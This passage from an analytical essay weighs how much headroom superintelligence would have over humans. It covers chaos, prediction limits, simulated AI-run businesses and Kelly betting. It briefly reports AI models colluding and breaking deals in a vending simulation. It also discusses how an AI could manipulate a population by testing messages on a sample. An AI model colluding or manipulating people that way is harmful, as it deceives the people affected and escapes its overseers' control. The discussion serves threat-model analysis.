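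On the prior, Benthall argues that any change a system makes based on evidence counts as using data, so any other change would be a lucky guess. This is true of an ideal Bayesian predictor, whose prior covers every hypothesis it will ever consider. Real predictors leave most hypotheses out, and Bayes' rule can't add them, because a hypothesis with a prior of zero still has a probability of zero after any amount of data. The earlier forecaster that can state only one fixed probability has this problem, because it gives no weight to the possibility that the sensor matters. If someone rewrites its code to allow a separate probability for each sensor reading, it can make full use of the sensor it already has.

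This change could count as a better prior. It could also count as a gain in accuracy, if whoever rewrote the code had the broader prior all along and the old code applied it badly. Either way, changing the code improved the predictions. AI researchers made a change of this kind when they replaced older network designs with the transformer, and an AI system could do the same to itself. Only something close to Solomonoff's predictor, which already considers every program, would have little to gain from such a change.

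Benthall's table gives no limit for data, but more data of the same kind soon helps very little. A forecaster who estimates the coin's chance of heads from n tosses has an avoidable loss of about 0.72/n bits per toss, which is 0.007 bits after 100 tosses and 0.0007 after 1,000. The sensor provides a new kind of data and lowers the loss by 0.242 bits.

In some fields a system can produce its own data. AlphaZero learned chess from only the rules, by playing against itself, and a system that writes proofs can have a computer check them. Benthall's argument is therefore weakest for mathematics and programming, the skills an AI system would most need to improve its own code. But testing a new way of training AI usually takes a lot of hardware.

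The remaining claim is that a system with fixed hardware and no new data can't improve forever. This is true because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them must be the best. But we can't infer from this how capable the best program is.

### How far are humans from the limits?

In 2016 the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued more directly from unpredictability. He thinks there is likely a limit to intelligence, just as there is a limit to how precisely engineers can cut a metal part. He argued that uncertainty builds up as we look further ahead, and past some point more computing power no longer helps. Anderson had argued in 2010 that the complexity of the environment limits prediction and therefore intelligence.

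Part of the concern is that possibilities multiply. If an agent has ten options at each step and checks every sequence, looking one step further takes ten times as much computing. A computer a million times as fast would let it look only six steps further.

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* is partly a reply to these two authors. Sotala points out that humans may be far from the limits, and argues that the limits don't show that AI would take long to overtake humans. Lawrence doesn't really dispute the first point, and tends to agree with Bostrom that growth would level off far above human level. Sotala also notes that experts don't check every sequence. An experienced firefighter usually recognises the type of fire and knows at once what to do, and machine learning similarly works by finding regularities that make most possibilities irrelevant.

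The research on expertise cited in Sotala's paper suggests where more skill helps. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed experts who perform well, including weather forecasters, livestock judges, chess masters and accountants. Those he listed as performing badly included clinical psychologists, court judges and stockbrokers. An unpredictable subject can explain bad performance, but so can poor feedback. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon learns the result, but an intelligence analyst may never find out who was right.

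In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that nobody can develop skilled intuition about the future price of individual shares or about long-term politics, because these offer practically no reliable cues. To show how much can depend on chance, they asked what the 20th century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. But they put poker and warfare in a different group, because good moves reliably improve the chance of success even though the results are uncertain. A poker player can therefore improve for decades without getting better at predicting the next card.

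Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, make the most careful case for low headroom, meaning a small gap between human performance and the best performance possible. Headroom can be low because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as in noughts and crosses, or because nobody could do it well. Their main example of the second kind is predicting a chaotic system. Even an unlimited intellect couldn't predict the path of Heninger's pinball for more than a few dozen bounces. Heninger and Johnson accept that many other tasks have plenty of headroom, including chess, where the best machines have been ahead of the best people since 1997.

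*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) suggests that human behaviour is partly chaotic. According to the paper, small errors in predicting chaotic neurons typically grow severalfold in less than a second, so even a near-perfect copy of someone's brain would soon behave differently from the original. An AI system therefore couldn't plan a manipulation by testing thousands of sentences on a simulated copy of its victim and choosing the one that works.

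Limits to predicting individual behavior would protect one person from very precise manipulation, but they would protect a population much less. Suppose one message persuades 5% of its readers and another persuades 7%. Nobody can predict which readers will be persuaded, but among a million readers the better message will persuade about 20,000 more, give or take a few hundred. The sender can find the better message by testing both on a sample, without simulating anyone's brain.

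A common reply to the argument that chaos makes superintelligence impossible is that the same reasoning would rule out human intelligence. The argument is that plans need predictions and much of the world is chaotic, but humans live in the same chaotic world. To reach a conclusion about AI alone, the argument also needs the premise that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. This premise is hard to defend because it would also rule out most future progress by humans.

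I think the reply works against the general argument but not against particular ceilings. Nobody will forecast daily weather a year ahead, and the fact that humans share this limit doesn't remove it. But a ceiling on one prediction may not limit the task we care about. Professional pinball players score far more than beginners, even though neither can predict a free ball for long. The professionals catch the ball on a flipper, aim at a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them, and avoid the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic. AI Impacts agrees that an AI could beat people at pinball by avoiding those areas or by reacting faster.

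### Does intelligence matter less for long-term plans?

Humans could be close to the limits in long-term strategy even if they are far from them in engineering. Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* compares two imagined competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI. They expect AI to far surpass people at engineering, where we can test a design or a program as soon as it is finished. But nobody can judge a ten-year company strategy with confidence until the company has followed it, and the world becomes so unpredictable over ten years that a brilliant plan does little better than a good rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman therefore doubt that the firm run by AI would have much advantage.

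Weather forecasting fits this picture, since complex models gradually lose their lead over historical averages as they look further ahead. To show that the same thing happens with people, Barak and Edelman use the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests, from a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues:

| Occupation | Average test score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
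| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores on cognitive tests. The leaders who make long-term decisions earn more than doctors but score lower on these tests.

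AI Impacts objects that the scores don't support this conclusion. Working out which rules of thumb suit a chaotic business, and when to use them, can take great skill. Each extra bit of intelligence may help less in such a business, but that doesn't mean the best possible performance is easy to reach. If companies also want charisma, and few candidates have both charisma and a high score, they will often hire someone with a lower score.

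A rough calculation supports the objection. Suppose companies choose their heads from the most suitable thousandth of people, and suitability has a correlation of 0.25 with test scores. On a bell curve, the top thousandth average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean, so the people chosen would have test scores averaging 0.25 × 3.37, or 0.84, standard deviations above the mean. That is almost exactly the figure for heads of large Swedish firms, yet the model has no diminishing returns, because an extra point of intelligence makes someone more suitable by the same amount at every level.

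The table contains some evidence against Barak and Edelman. They count a decision as long-term partly by how many people it involves, yet the average score of chief executives rises from 5.8 in the smallest firms to 6.7 in the largest. The differences between professions may also reflect how people are selected more than the work they do. Medical schools choose students largely by their grades, while mayors have to win elections.

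Barak and Edelman also expect long tasks to be hard to learn by reinforcement, because an agent that rarely finishes has few successes to learn from. This obstacle is real, but it shrinks quickly as the agent becomes more reliable at each step, as with the 20-step problems discussed earlier.

### Tests of AI as a manager

Since 2025 several groups have tested how well AI agents run a business, mostly in simulations. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), each agent manages a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. It has to use sales records and social media to infer how satisfied customers are and how much they would pay. Meanwhile, competitors improve and the economy changes.

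Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million in its best of three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol reached $11.3 million once but went bankrupt in its other two runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached $2.4 million. The other 13 models never finished with more money than they started with. A fixed set of simple rules that used no language model made $15.8 million.

A rule of thumb did best, as Barak and Edelman might expect, but the rules had an advantage because Chen and colleagues chose their settings after trying many in the simulator. The rules also earned far less than the maximum, which Chen and colleagues loosely estimate at $2.2 billion, about 140 times as much. That estimate adds up what every group of customers could be made to pay. A manager would first have to find out those amounts, so the most a real agent could earn is probably lower. Still, it would be surprising if a few fixed rules had already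 reached that limit.

The long horizon doesn't seem to be the only difficulty. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested finished with less money than it started with, though 50 days may be too short to recover the cost of attracting customers. Better forecasts did accompany better results. Each week the agents had to forecast their cash four weeks ahead, and in the first month Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three of the weakest models.

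Some newer models have beaten simple rules in a similar test. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight AI-run companies in the same market for 500 days, each starting with $500,000, then repeated the test, replacing each AI in turn with a fixed-rule company. GPT-6 Astra gained $117,000 on average, GPT-5.6 Sol $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max $8,000, while the fixed-rule company lost $47,000. The other five models did worse than the fixed-rule company, and the weakest lost $435,000.

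Other tests show mixed results. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), eleven models managed a company's finances, and 16% of the runs survived the full 132 simulated months. Larger models weren't reliably better, which supports Barak and Edelman. In *MerchantBench*, a simulated year of running an online store, the best AI finished with 27.3% of the average net assets of human participants. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year from a simulated vending machine. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 came first with $11,182 in a version where AIs compete. Competition lowers profits, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

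Skill clearly matters over a year or so in business simulations. People in MerchantBench finished with almost four times as much money as the best AI, and in CEO Arena the best and worst models finished $550,000 apart. If the results were mostly unpredictable, good and bad managers would have ended up with similar amounts on average. These simulations can't show whether skill matters over ten years, because they contain only the surprises their designers thought of.

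Results from real businesses are worse, but for ordinary reasons. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its office. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the AI into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop became profitable after Anthropic gave it newer models and better tools. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI costs at least as much to run as the café takes in.

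The most recent test was too short to involve much strategy. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with a loss of $89 per business and no sales. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the individual results, including a funeral programme printing service that made two sales and lost $503.

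A manager can avoid selling metal cubes at a loss without a long-range forecast. These failures show that AI is still worse than people at parts of management, so we can't infer from them whether its advantage would be small once it had caught up.

### What a gambler can do with a limited forecast

A result from gambling shows how much an AI system might still gain if its predictions were already as accurate as possible. In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out how fast a gambler's money can grow when the gambler has imperfect information.

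Take the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and a bookmaker who offers even odds, so that a winning dollar returns two. Before each toss, the gambler divides all their money between heads and tails. If a share q was on the side that comes up, their money is multiplied by 2q. In logarithms, it grows by

log₂ 2q = 1 − log₂ 1/q.

The last term is the log loss of a forecaster who gave that outcome a probability of q. On average, then,

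growth rate = 1 − average log loss,

in bits per toss, where one bit means that the money doubles. The gambler therefore does best by dividing the money according to the true probabilities, with 70% on heads and 30% on tails. This has the same effect as betting 40% of it on heads and keeping the rest.

With the sensor, the gambler divides the money 95–5 or 45–55, depending on which coin is in use. The table shows what happens to one dollar if the tosses come out in roughly the expected proportions.

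| Gambler | Log loss (bits per toss) | Growth rate (bits per toss) | Tosses needed to double the money | One dollar after 100 tosses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believes heads has a 90% chance | 1.103 | −0.103 | Never | Less than a tenth of a cent |
| Believes heads has a 50% chance | 1.000 | 0 | Never | $1 |
| Knows heads has a 70% chance | 0.881 | 0.119 | 8.4 | About $3,700 |
| Reads the sensor correctly | 0.640 | 0.360 | 2.8 | About $70 billion |
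| Foresees every toss | 0 | 1 | 1 | About 10³⁰ dollars |

Without a sensor, no amount of intelligence would improve the forecasts of the gambler who knows only the 70%, but their money still grows exponentially. They typically have a million dollars after 168 tosses, compared with 55 for the gambler with the sensor and 20 for the one who foresees every toss. In this example, the limit on prediction slows the growth of the gambler's wealth but doesn't limit how much they can eventually have.

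Small differences in prediction still matter a great deal because they compound. After 100 tosses, the gambler with the sensor is typically about 19 million times as rich as the one without. An agent that already predicts almost as well as possible might still have good reason to devote a lot of resources to a slightly better forecast.

Winnings depend on betting skill as well as on the forecast. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 70% of the time maximizes their average winnings by betting everything on heads at each toss. But that average comes from the rare cases in which every toss lands heads, and the chance that they have any money left after 20 tosses is 0.08%.

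The analogy fails partly because money isn't intelligence. An AI system could spend money on chips and sensors, but each improvement might cost more than the last, as in Benthall's equation. The analogy also fails because no bookmaker can keep accepting larger and larger bets. If the largest bet allowed is $1,000, a gambler who knows the coin's 70% bias gains an average of $400 a toss however rich they are, so their wealth grows linearly.

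Bookmakers also learn, and once their odds reflect the 70%, a gambler without the sensor can't expect to make money, even though their forecasts are as good as before. The gambler with the sensor still gains 0.242 bits a toss, which is exactly how much better their forecasts are than the bookmaker's. A forecaster at the floor therefore makes no profit against rivals who predict equally well. However, unlike the gambler, a real agent can often change the outcome it is betting on.

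The analogy also assumes that the gambler can bet many times. With one toss a minute, a gambler who knows the coin's 70% bias doubles their money about every eight minutes. If each bet took five years to settle, as a company's strategy might, doubling would take 42 years, or 14 with the sensor.
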